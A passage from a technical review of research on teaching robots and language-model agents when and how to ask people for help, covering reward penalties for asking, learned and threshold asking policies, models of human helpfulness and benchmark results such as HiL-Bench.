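A reward that arrives only at the end gives a learning agent little guidance along the way, so Chi and colleagues used reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for intermediate progress. At every step, the robot gained points for getting closer to the target and lost points for being off the described route. Without that penalty, it learned to ask at every step.

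In new buildings, the robot completed 47.1% of routes without help. With a threshold of 0.2, it completed 63.3% and asked 0.96 questions per task. With a threshold of 0.5, it completed 80.7% and asked 1.99 questions. The learned policy completed 59.8% with 0.85 questions per task when the penalty per question was 0.4, and 73.2% with 1.92 questions when the penalty was 0.1.

Chi and colleagues judge the two methods roughly equal at the same rate of asking. In their results, the learned policy appears slightly better in familiar buildings and slightly worse in new ones. In familiar buildings, it completed 79.0% of routes with 1.25 questions, while a threshold of 0.3 completed 75.9% with 1.34. A learned asking policy may adapt too closely to its training buildings, as a task policy can, and a threshold may be less prone to this because it has only one number to fit.

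The learned policy was more robust to wrong answers. Chi and colleagues varied how often the simulated user gave a wrong answer, which was usually a direction close to the right one. The table shows the results in new buildings for a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1 for asking.

| Wrong answers | Threshold: success | Threshold: questions | Learned: success | Learned: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
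| None | 80.7% | 1.99 | 73.2% | 1.92 |
| 20% | 68.8% | 1.99 | 73.1% | 2.69 |
| 40% | 56.2% | 1.94 | 72.2% | 4.44 |

The learned policy maintained its success by asking more than twice as often. With 40% of answers wrong, it asked 2.5 more questions per task than the threshold policy and succeeded 16 percentage points more often. This was worthwhile under the reward used in training, since the extra successes added about 0.64 and the extra questions subtracted 0.25. A person might still object to answering four or five questions on every trip.

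### Choosing what to ask

These robots could signal that they needed help but could not choose what kind. *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) gave the asking policy five options. It could request a description of the robot's current location, a description of the goal, or a subgoal, meaning an easier target on the way. It could also let the task policy make a move, or declare the current goal finished. The system is hierarchical because the asking policy decides whether the task policy acts and which goal it pursues.

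The robot keeps its goals in a stack and pursues the one on top. If it is looking for a rice cooker and receives a statue in the hallway as a subgoal, the statue goes on top of the stack. When the robot declares the statue found, it removes it from the stack and resumes looking for the rice cooker. The helper chose each subgoal to be roughly halfway along the shortest route to the current goal. In the main experiments, the stack could hold only two goals, so the robot could not ask for a subgoal of a subgoal.

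The researchers first trained the task policy on detailed lists of rooms and nearby objects instead of camera images. They then removed many of the details to imitate a robot whose perception gets worse when it leaves the simulator. When the agent asked about its location or the goal, the answer restored the missing details. The researchers kept the task policy fixed while they trained the asking policy with reinforcement learning. Each move or request carried a penalty of 0.01, and ending the task added a penalty equal to the remaining distance to the goal.

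The paper reports that asking for help improved success up to sevenfold. The table compares the learned policy with a robot that could not ask for help and with one that made about as many requests of each kind, but made most of them at random points.

| Test | No help | Random timing | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar building, new starting room | 43.4% | 78.8% | 85.8% |
| Familiar building, new type of object | 16.4% | 68.5% | 78.2% |
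| New building | 3.0% | 12.7% | 19.8% |

The sevenfold gain refers to the rise in success rate from 3.0% to 19.8% in new buildings, a factor of 6.6. In slides for a 2022 conference, Nguyen and colleagues give the range across all three tests as two to seven times. The baseline was very weak because that robot had lost much of its information and could not recover it. In new buildings, the learned policy succeeded 1.6 times as often as asking at random times, but it still failed four tasks in five.

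The helper was also close to ideal. It was a program that was always available and had access to the robot's position, the goal and the best route. If the robot asked for a subgoal when it was already next to the one the helper would have given, the helper described the next move instead. As in *Help, Anna!*, using the help was the harder part, since a robot that could reach every subgoal perfectly succeeded in 92.6% of tasks in new buildings.

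There is good evidence that the policy learned to distinguish between kinds of help. It asked about the goal once, at the start, and made most of its subgoal requests in the middle of a task, after the robot had tried to reach the goal directly. When the researchers trained a policy with a helper that ignored the kind of request and answered a random kind instead, its success rate in new buildings was 16.1%, compared with 19.8% for the policy with a cooperative helper.

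Enlarging the stack so that the robot could ask for subgoals of subgoals raised success in new buildings from 21.6% to 33.5% on validation tasks, but lowered it from 86.9% to 83.2% when only the starting room was new. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the robot overestimated the value of subgoals and asked for more of them than it needed.

### A separate policy over a frozen agent

In *Ask4Help*, Singh, Weihs and colleagues (2022) added an asking policy to EmbCLIP, at the time the best published agent for two household tasks. They retrained EmbCLIP on three-quarters of its usual training scenes and froze its parameters. They then used the remaining scenes to train a small additional network to hand control to an expert when needed. This network takes in the agent's internal summary of the task so far and decides at each step whether the agent or the expert acts. During training, the expert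 was a program that planned the best actions.

For object search, the reward subtracted 10 if the task failed, 1 for the first request for help in a task, and 0.01 for every step the expert took. The large initial penalty discouraged the agent from calling the expert if it could manage alone, but after the first call, a few more expert steps added little to the penalty. In one test, the expert took an average of 17 steps per task, which would bring the penalty to 1.17. If later rewards are not discounted, that much help is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 11.7 percentage points.

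People differ in how many interruptions they will accept to avoid a failure. To train a single policy for a range of preferences, Singh and colleagues drew a failure penalty between 1 and 30 at random for each training task and gave it to the policy as an extra input. Users can then change the penalty without retraining the policy. If the penalty is 30, it is worth asking for 17 steps of help even if they raise the success rate by only 3.9 percentage points. If the penalty is 1, it is never worth asking for that much help, because the penalty for asking is larger than the penalty for failing.

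In object search, the asking policy raised success from 52% to 86%, with the expert taking 13% of the steps. At another setting, the expert took 17% of the steps and success exceeded 92%. With random handovers, the expert had to take 41% of the steps for success to exceed 90%. The threshold rule from *Just Ask* also did worse than the asking policy at every level of help, even though its underlying agent had trained on all the scenes.

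Chi and colleagues, by contrast, found a near tie between the two methods. Their learned policy had to learn navigation and asking together, while Singh and colleagues trained only the decision to ask. The newer policy could also use the agent's memory of its search, whereas the threshold rule depended only on the next move. Either difference might explain the contrasting results, but neither paper tests this.

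The second task was to return the objects in a room to their original arrangement. The frozen agent succeeded 7% of the time alone and 90.4% of the time with the expert taking 39% of the steps. With a threshold rule, the expert took 63% of the steps and the success rate was 89.9%. Since the expert succeeded 92.8% of the time by itself, it probably supplied most of the skill. In object search, when Singh and colleagues replaced the frozen agent with one that moved at random, the asking policy gave the expert 99% of the steps.

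The researchers also tested the object-search policy with 11 people from their own research organisation. When the agent asked for help, a participant saw its camera view and an overhead view of the building, and steered it with a keyboard. Across 131 tasks, the agent succeeded 81.6% of the time with human helpers, 87.7% with the planning program and 55.7% with no help. People often ended the search when the object was visible but the agent was still more than a metre away, which counted as a failure. The policy seems fairly robust to replacing the planning program with people, although these helpers had volunteered and were waiting to be asked.

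Freezing the agent has a drawback. It learns nothing from the expert, so it may ask for help again in exactly the same situation.

### Simulated helpers and priced questions

All five projects trained their agents in indoor simulators, with helpers that answered immediately, however often they were asked. Most of these helpers knew the best action from anywhere in the building. The assistants in *Help, Anna!* knew only certain routes, but they never gave false directions. Human helpers and wrong directions appeared only in testing. The only unreliable helper in training ignored which kind of help the robot had requested. Simulated helpers made long training runs practical. Singh and colleagues, for example, trained their asking policy for 15 million steps. With simulated helpers, designers also set the penalty for asking themselves, without measuring how much people mind being asked.

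*Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assigns a different penalty to each type of question. Its simulated robot must find a particular object, such as one laptop among several. It can ask about the object's appearance (a penalty of 0.182), which room or region it is in (0.162), which way to go (0.240), or whether an object in view is the right one (0.103). The penalties are based on a language model's ratings of how much different kinds of information in human-written navigation texts would narrow a search. A successful task scores e^(−total penalty), so a success after one question about which way to go and one confirmation scores 0.71.

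The robot's asking policy also needs no training of its own. A general-purpose model that handles images and text receives the relative prices, the number of questions left and the answers so far, and decides whether to ask. With the open model Qwen3.5-8B, the robot succeeded in 35.3% of tasks and asked 3.6 questions on average. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it succeeded in 41.6%.

Showing the model the penalties for asking mainly reduced unnecessary questions. Another navigation agent, GTA, asked 8.3 questions per task when it could ask freely and succeeded 26.7% of the time. When it was shown the penalties, it asked 3.4 questions per task and succeeded 26.0% of the time. Its weighted score rose from 6.4% to 15.9%, almost entirely because it asked fewer questions.

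The benefit of asking is less clear on this measure. The Qwen robot succeeded in 20.0% of tasks without asking questions. Zhao and colleagues report a weighted score of 14.2% for this version and 21.4% for the version that asks. Their formula should not penalize a robot that asks nothing, so its weighted score should also be 20.0%. The lower score is consistent with a penalty for the appearance and region details that this version received at the start. Without that penalty, asking improves the weighted score by only 1.4 percentage points.

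The helper in this work is still a program, and the benchmark penalizes each question according to how much the answer reveals. That makes sense for measuring how independently a robot can navigate, but it may be a poor guide to the burden on a person. Asking for confirmation carries less than half the penalty of asking for a route, even though either would interrupt the person.

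## How do robots learn when a person's help is worth requesting?

A stuck robot may need help, but the person on call may not be able to free it. The programs that helped the navigation agents usually had access to the best route, but a human operator can send a robot into a worse spot, and a robot left alone sometimes recovers. A policy for asking people for help therefore has to estimate both how well the robot would do alone and how much this particular person's help would add.

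Suppose an exploring robot is stuck in a tunnel and will cover no new ground in the next minute. If the operator doesn't understand the obstacle, asking for help won't change that. Later, the robot is moving slowly and would cover 5 square metres in a minute alone, or 15 with a good waypoint from the operator. A rule based on low progress would favour asking in the tunnel, even though only the later request is worth making.

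Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, measured how much human operators help a robot explore. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels, and each could place one waypoint per mission. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and compared the area the robot covered with and without the waypoint. Experienced and intermediate operators increased the area covered, but the 11 novices made no statistically significant difference, and some of their waypoints reduced it. In one mission, the robot did better alone than with human help.

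Asking people to rate their own skill would not have shown whose help was worth requesting. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence, novices gave themselves 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. Novices were also especially likely to want the robot to ask for help explicitly, although their help added the least. These comparisons are rough because only five participants were experienced, and the statistical analysis seems to count each person's four missions as independent, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are.

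### Asking on the robot's own prospects

Earlier methods mostly estimated how well the robot would do and assumed that the helper would do better. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020), a robot chose at the start of each task whether to act or hand over to a person. The penalty was 1 for a handover and 5 for a failure. If the robot succeeds with probability p and the person with probability q, the expected penalty is 5(1 − p) for acting and 1 + 5(1 − q) for handing over, so the robot should hand over when q − p exceeds 0.2.

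In their experiments, Rigter and colleagues set q to 1. Apart from a bonus that encourages the robot to try unfamiliar tasks, the robot then hands over when p is below 0.8. With a person who succeeds 70% of the time, that threshold should be 0.5. They left predicting human performance to future work.

In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) had an agent ask for help when its return was hard to predict. The variance of a return R is E[R²] − E[R]², and most reinforcement learning methods already estimate E[R]. If the agent receives reward r now and return R′ afterwards, R² equals r² + 2γrR′ + γ²R′², where γ is the discount factor, so the agent can learn E[R²] step by step, much as it learns E[R]. After training, it asks for help whenever the variance exceeds a preset threshold.

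Singi and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where the helper was a program that always gave good advice. Their variance-based agent made no requests during training, whereas each agent trained with a penalty for asking made about 70,000. The two kinds of agent performed similarly in a world full of traps. In a world with a risky shortcut, the agent trained with the penalty did better because it learned to head for the shortcut and ask for help there. The variance-based agent took the longer route because it had learned its route without a helper.

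Variance is also a poor guide when failure is certain. If a robot is stuck and will earn nothing whatever it does, its return has no variance, so it would never ask for help, even if an operator could free it at once. *REALM* (2025) uses the robot's uncertainty to choose between kinds of help as well, but uncertainty about the robot's next movement doesn't measure the operator's skill. Robot planners that set a confidence threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method for keeping errors below a chosen rate, don't measure it either.

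*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) focuses mainly on robots that get stuck. Its method, PAINT, trains simulated robots that can enter irreversible states, which they can't leave without help. For example, a robot arm may push the object it needs off the table. A classifier estimates the probability that the current state is reversible, and the robot requests a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. The robot therefore asks once it seems to be stuck, although a penalty also teaches it to avoid such states. Asking before an irreversible step is harder, and researchers have proved some guarantees for it.

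The helper in PAINT also labels past states as reversible or irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too, so a binary search can find the first irreversible state in a run of 1,000 steps with about ten labels. On two object-handling tasks, the robots needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Being stuck justifies a request here only because a reset always works in the simulator. PAINT uses help only during training, so it doesn't address what a trained robot should do with a fallible operator.

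### Putting a price on a person's effort

In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) studied a robot that picks up food with a fork for people who can't feed themselves. It can approach a piece of food in six ways or ask the user which way is best. They treated this as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which each choice earns a reward but doesn't affect the next situation. LinUCB, a standard algorithm for such problems, estimates each option's reward as a linear function of what the agent observes, then adds a bonus for uncertainty.

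Banerjee and colleagues' robot compares a pessimistic estimate for its best option with an optimistic one for the runner-up. Suppose it estimates the chance of success at 0.6 ± 0.1 for the best option and 0.5 ± 0.2 for the runner-up. The runner-up could be as good as 0.7 and the best option as bad as 0.5, so the robot might lose 0.2 by trusting its first choice. It asks for help when this gap exceeds a constant times the user's predicted workload. The gap reflects the value of help only if the user knows the right answer, which Banerjee and colleagues assumed.

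Researchers based the robot's penalty for asking on data from people. In an online study, 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 people with mobility limitations and three occupational therapists simulating such limitations answered a robot's questions, often while doing another task, and rated their workload after each answer. The researchers used these ratings to predict workload from the kind of question and the questions that came before it, so the penalty can change during a meal.

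Nineteen people, one with limited mobility, then tested a real robot arm. Success was 26% higher than with a LinUCB robot that never asked, and the increase in workload was 47% smaller than with a robot that always asked. The robot usually asked about the banana and handled the carrot and cantaloupe by itself.

The results depended on whose workload data the researchers used. On a scale from 0 to 1, average workload was 0.36 for people without mobility limitations and 0.40 for people with them. In simulation, a policy using the first group's data asked for help with about 87% of foods, while one using the second group's data asked for help with about 33%. Average success per attempt was 0.67 with the first policy and 0.34 with the second. These figures come from only three runs, but they suggest that a modest error in the workload estimate could stop a robot from requesting help that some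 users would have been willing to give.

### Estimating what the helper will add

A person's help is useful only if they agree to give it. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, studied this with real people in a virtual office, where a lost delivery robot asked them to lead it to a room. In the first experiment, 140 people received 1,260 requests. They led the robot to the right room 29% of the time and ignored it 45% of the time.

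The researchers fitted a model in which the probability of help is 1/(1 + e^(−f)), with

f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ.

Here h is the person's general helpfulness, which averages 0, b is how busy they are, and ρ is how often the robot has asked at recent meetings. An average person with free time (b = 0) helps with probability 0.49. If the robot has asked at two of the last five meetings (ρ = 0.4), the probability is 0.20 for someone with just enough time to help (b = 1/7) and 0.04 for someone with barely enough time for their own task (b = 1/3).

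The robot can't observe h, so it starts with a belief about h and revises that belief after each response. In a second experiment with 100 people, this robot made 7.8 requests per session, compared with 9.6 for a robot that ignored differences between people and 10.4 for one that ignored how busy they were. It also received slightly more help than either. Nanavati and colleagues warn that such a policy may place an unfair burden on people known to be helpful, many of whom could be women.

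A robot that estimates a person's willingness to help can sometimes also change it. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) gives an example in which a person refused two requests and the robot's estimate fell to 5%. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors. The person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%.

A willing person may still lack the knowledge to help. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a robot's requests for help and other people carried them out in a browser game. Helpers who saw reference information, such as the names of robot parts, succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those who didn't see it. In a separate experiment with requests written by language models, the rates were 73.9% and 57.5%. In the repair task, helpers without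 the reference information did better when a request described a part's shape or colour as well as naming it, so the value of asking depends partly on how the robot words its request.

More help isn't necessarily better. Igbinedion and Karaman (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, let a human operator steer a simulated robot for a limited number of steps after each request. The robot reached its target in all ten test tasks when the limit was 25 steps and in nine when it was 50. One failure is weak evidence that the longer limit hurts performance, but that limit raised the person's share of the work from 37% to 52% without any visible benefit.

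### Learning from past interventions

Jiang and colleagues trained their exploring robot to recognise when an intervention was likely to be followed by progress. Two models simulated the operators in its 134 training missions, one predicting where a novice would place a waypoint and the other where an expert would. Both models were based on the tunnel study, so the training data derives from at most 108 real interventions (27 people in four missions each).

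At each step of the POMDP, the robot either carries on or sends an alert. It can observe its speed, its change of position, the area explored, the time since its last alert and a local map of obstacles. A neural network summarizes a sequence of recent observations, and the robot uses this summary instead of an explicit belief about what it can't observe, such as the operator's skill.

The network uses this summary to estimate the action values of alerting and carrying on. It also makes two auxiliary predictions, each between 0 and 1. The autonomy score predicts how much progress the robot will make alone, and the helpfulness score predicts how much will follow an intervention. The mission records supply the correct answers for training. Only the action values determine whether the robot asks, but learning the two predictions helps the network keep relevant information in the summary.

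The researchers used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed records without trying new actions. The value of an action is estimated from the next n rewards and the best value available after them:

Q(zₜ, aₜ) ≈ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(zₜ₊ₙ, a′),

where z is the summary. Taking the maximum can cause trouble. If the records contain few alerts from open tunnels, the network may greatly overestimate the value of such an alert, and it never gets to send one and discover the mistake. Jiang and colleagues therefore used conservative Q-learning, which penalises high value estimates for actions that are rare in the records.

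The table shows the rewards. "Progress" means an increase in the explored area.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A step with progress | +1 |
| A step without progress | −1 |
| Alert, operator intervenes, progress follows | +6 to +11 |
| Alert, operator intervenes, no progress follows | −1 |
| Alert, no response, robot makes progress | −1 |
| Alert, no response, robot stays stuck | +1 |

The reward for a successful intervention is 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the increase in area. With area in square metres, an increase of 1 earns 8.3 and an increase of 5 earns 10.9, so large improvements earn little more than moderate ones.

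The reward has no fixed penalty for an alert and doesn't subtract what the robot would have achieved alone. Progress after an answered alert earns at least 6, while the same progress without an alert earns 1. Counting only the immediate reward, a robot certain to make progress without help would still gain by asking if an answered alert had more than about a 30% chance of being followed by progress. The trained policy asked far less often than this incentive would suggest. The penalty on rare actions may explain this, since the records probably contain few alerts from robots that were doing well, but Jiang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

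### Results in simulation

The researchers compared the policy with three alternatives on new maps, using simulated operators who responded immediately. The first was their hand-written threshold rule for robots that had stopped moving or exploring. The second sent an alert when the autonomy score was below 0.2 and the helpfulness score was above 0.2. The third was a version of LinUCB that learned when to ask for help, using the same records and rewards, but treated each decision separately. The researchers also trained versions of their policy without one or both auxiliary predictions.

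The table gives the total area explored and the area gained in the 10 seconds after an alert, both in square metres.

| Policy | Expert: total | Expert: after alert | Novice: total | Novice: after alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 199.0 | 7.1 | 189.7 | 5.3 |
| Score-based | 218.6 | 9.4 | 205.4 | 6.9 |
| LinUCB | 224.3 | 9.9 | 205.8 | 8.0 |
| Learned, no auxiliary predictions | 220.2 | 10.5 | 198.6 | 6.7 |
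| Learned, autonomy only | 224.5 | 11.2 | 215.9 | 8.1 |
| Learned, helpfulness only | 226.7 | 12.0 | 203.8 | 9.5 |
| Learned, both predictions | 232.0 | 15.0 | 217.0 | 12.0 |

With expert operators, the full policy explored 17% more than the threshold rule but only 3% more than LinUCB. With novices, it explored 14% and 5% more, respectively. Without its two auxiliary predictions, the policy explored no more than LinUCB, so planning ahead alone gave it no advantage. Jiang and colleagues did not test LinUCB with these predictions, so their results don't show how much planning adds once the predictions are available.

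With novice operators, predicting autonomy accounted for nearly all the extra area. Adding the helpfulness prediction raised the total by only 1 square metre but raised the gain after each alert from 8.1 to 12.0. Estimating the value of help seems to have improved the timing of requests more than the mission as a whole.

Progress after an alert can include progress the robot would have made anyway. To check for this, the researchers replayed 40 randomly chosen states with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with the intervention (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0), so the simulated help was useful on average. Because the states were random, the replay doesn't show whether the policy asked when help was most useful.

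### Results with people and a real robot

Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, as it explored an outdoor area. Each completed three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the threshold rule and one with the learned policy. They also had to check the labels on objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch the robot all the time. They could place waypoints whether or not the robot had asked for help.

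| Measure | No alerts | Threshold | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that succeeded | – | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more than with the threshold rule and sent 37% fewer alerts, and participants reported the lowest workload. These differences were statistically significant, but the differences in trust and in how useful people found the alerts were not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people may find threshold alerts easier to understand because the robot has usually just stopped when one arrives.

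This is unusually good evidence for a learned asking policy, because the policy was trained in simulation and then tested with real people and a real robot. The reason for the improvement is less clear. Multiplying the averages gives about eight successful alerts per session for the threshold rule and about seven for the learned policy, so more successful alerts can't explain the larger area. Each intervention may have helped more, or fewer interruptions may have left people better able to supervise.

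Two of the measures favour policies that ask for help less often. The first counts an alert as successful if the operator intervened and progress followed before the next alert or the end of the session. That allows about 35 seconds on average with 17 alerts in 10 minutes, compared with 56 seconds with 10.7 alerts. The second is progress per alert, which Jiang and colleagues report as 73 square metres for the learned policy and 50 for the threshold rule. It divides all the ground explored, including ground that had nothing to do with the alerts, by the number of alerts. Adding one useless alert to an average session without alerts would have given a score of 569.

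The physical study compared the learned policy only with the threshold rule. In simulation, LinUCB had come much closer to the learned policy's performance than the threshold rule had, so a simpler learned rule might have achieved much of the same improvement with Spot. The study also covered only one exploration task in one environment.

Because so few participants were experienced, the study was a weak test of whether the policy can distinguish between helpers. Helpfulness scores averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of only 0.08 across participants. The network predicted 0.63 on average, but it could have come that close without learning much about individual operators.

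The reward for unanswered alerts could cause problems when the operator is busy or away, because a stuck robot gets more reward for calling than for staying silent, even when help is unlikely. In the office model, by contrast, repeated requests make a busy person less likely to help.

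## How are language-model agents trained to ask the user?

A language-model agent puts its requests into words, so it has to learn what to ask as well as when. The exploring robot could only send an alert, and the operator then worked out what was wrong. A programming agent that lacks a fact must ask for it precisely enough for the user to supply it. In nearly all the training described below, another language model played the user.

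### A request as a tool call

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers give it a list of tools for tasks such as searching a codebase, running a command or opening a web page. When the model writes a tool's name and inputs in an agreed format, a program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model submits its work.

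Language-model agents ask for help by calling an additional tool, named ask_user in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and ask_human in HiL-Bench. Both tools take a question and return the reply as text. In POMDP terms, the call is an action and the reply is an observation. The same network chooses among searching, editing and asking, so the asking policy is part of the task policy.

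In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a user reports a confusing error after removing a column from a table of measurements. The agent explores the code, can't reproduce the error, and asks which sequence of operations caused it. The simulated user replies that the error appears only if someone first changes the table's list of required columns. The agent uses this information to fix the bug.

Sun and colleagues found that, before training, giving a model a tool for asking the user questions did not improve its performance on vague requests.

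### Why task success alone doesn't spare the user

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward Rᵢ with those of the others:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Aᵢ is called the advantage. Training makes every step of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

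Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and four of eight attempts succeed. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of +1, whether the agent asked one question or nine. If asking more questions raises the chance of success even slightly, training favours it, because the calculation does not include the user's time.

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for help from the reward. *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system, ReHAC, whose reward is the task score minus a fixed penalty for each step that a person carries out. The person takes over steps instead of answering questions. Before each step, a separate model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, decides whether ChatGPT or the person should act. ChatGPT stays unchanged, as does the underlying agent with some newer controllers.

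Feng and colleagues trained this policy offline, on about 2,000 recorded attempts at 141 questions that each required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Fourteen graduate students helped produce the attempts. Each step went at random to a student or to ChatGPT, so the records showed what tended to follow each choice.

With real people as helpers, ReHAC earned a higher reward than a version that prompted ChatGPT to decide when to hand over. ReHAC used about 30% more human steps than the prompted version when the penalty per human step was 0.06, and about 20% fewer when it was 0.1. The table shows results for a version that Feng and colleagues trained and tested with GPT-4 in place of the person. Scores are out of 100, with 8 points subtracted for each step the helper takes.

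| Who decides | Helper's share of steps | Task score | Score after paying for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT always acts | 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Helper always acts | 100% | 54.8 | 23.9 |
| Random choice | 51% | 42.7 | 27.3 |
| ChatGPT, following a prompt | 34% | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| ReHAC | 51% | 46.9 | 31.4 |

ReHAC's 4-point advantage over the random policy comes from timing, because both used about 1.9 helper steps per question. Its advantage over the prompt is about 2 points.

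### Charging for effort

A user who knows the answer to a question loses less time than one who has to look it up. A count of requests doesn't reflect this difference, but Sun and colleagues built it into the reward for their method, PPP (productive, proactive and personalized).

They started with programming and web-research tasks that had precise descriptions, and had a language model rewrite the descriptions to be vague. The average programming description shrank from 194 words to 11. A simulated user, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, kept the original description and answered the agent's questions. It also sorted each question by the effort of answering it:

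- A low-effort question has its answer in the original description.
- A medium-effort question does not, and the user ends up replying "I don't know".
- A high-effort question would send the user off to do more work, such as inspecting the code.

The agent's reward starts with its task score. The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. It also earns reward for following the user's stated preferences, such as receiving one question at a time.

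Under this reward, the agent can ask for several missing facts without penalty if the user already knows them, so it has to predict what the user knows. Suppose an answer would raise the task score by 0.2, and the question counts as medium-effort if the user doesn't know the answer. Ignoring the bonus, asking is worthwhile if the chance that the user knows is greater than one in three.

The algorithm weakens the incentive by limiting each attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1 when it computes advantages. Pestering the user therefore doesn't lower the reward for an attempt with a task score of zero, and the bonus doesn't raise the reward for one with a perfect score.

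Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters. In the main programming task, the agent had to list the functions that a bug fix would need to change. The task score measures how well this list matches the correct one. The interaction score is the percentage of sessions that required only low effort from the user. A wrong answer given without asking anything counts as high effort. The table shows the results of leaving out parts of the reward.

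| Training | Task score | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 |
| Everything except the effort term | 53.4 | 37.8 |
| Full reward | 56.3 | 75.6 |

Adding the effort term doubled the interaction score and changed the task score by only 3 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent trained without the term sends the user poor questions instead of dealing with real obstacles, which can also make its work worse. That explanation doesn't fit the agent trained on task success alone, which had the highest task score in the table. In web research, the effort term raised the interaction score only from 44.8 to 47.7.

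During training, the agent went from asking about 0.5 questions per session to about 1.2, and most of the increase was in low-effort questions. Medium-effort questions became more common at first and then rarer, as if the agent had learned to ask questions before learning which ones to choose. It asked almost no high-effort questions throughout. Without the effort term, both medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing.

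By the end of training, the agent asked at least one question in every session that began with a vague programming request, up from half, but still rarely asked when the request was precise. Training on both kinds of request gave it some incentive to distinguish them.

A preliminary experiment tested the penalties with and without the bonus. With neither, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, and 51% of them were good. With penalties alone, it asked 0.81, of which 90% were good, and with both, it asked 1.10, of which 93% were good. The number of good questions per task fell from 2.4 with neither to 1.0 with both, so the penalties also removed some good questions.

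The habit of asking carried over to a harder task, in which the agent had to repair the code as well as find the right functions. Training raised its success on 100 vague requests from 29% to about 36%, while its success on the precise versions fell from 55.8% to about 53%.

### Gaps that appear during the work

The gaps in HiL-Bench are harder to notice than those in an 11-word bug report, because many of them become visible only when the agent inspects a database or reads the code. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the ask tool but no access to the databases. Its questions uncovered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could inspect the databases.

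The benchmark's main measure of asking, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR / (P + R). An agent with a fairly high Ask-F1 can still fail a task, because the benchmark includes only gaps that must be resolved for the work to be correct.

The helper program treats broad questions as irrelevant and resolves only one gap when a question covers two. An agent can therefore get a low Ask-F1 for asking questions that a person would have understood.

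The table gives the percentage of tasks that leading models from early 2026 solved within three attempts, first with all the missing facts supplied and then with only the ask tool.

| Model | Database: all facts | Database: ask tool | Programming: all facts | Programming: ask tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
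| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, although each task had nearly four gaps on average. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of them were relevant. Claude had the best Ask-F1 on database tasks, at 57.5%, and the worst on programming, at 29.9%. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fall back on common engineering habits in programming, whereas they more easily recognise an undefined business term in a database as a gap.

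Newer models score much higher. On the public leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues maintain, Muse Wonder 1.0 led in early December 2026 with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. These figures appear to be the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts across both domains. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard but 24 in the paper, so the two sets of results aren't fully comparable. Within the leaderboard, though, Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Opus 4.6.

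A model would struggle to reach such scores without asking good questions, because the designers kept only tasks that their reference models almost never solved without asking. But the scores don't measure how many questions the new models needed, so users may have had to answer more of them. Scores also didn't rise with every release. Claude Opus 4.8 scored no better than Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol no better than GPT-5.5.

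### Rewarding the right question

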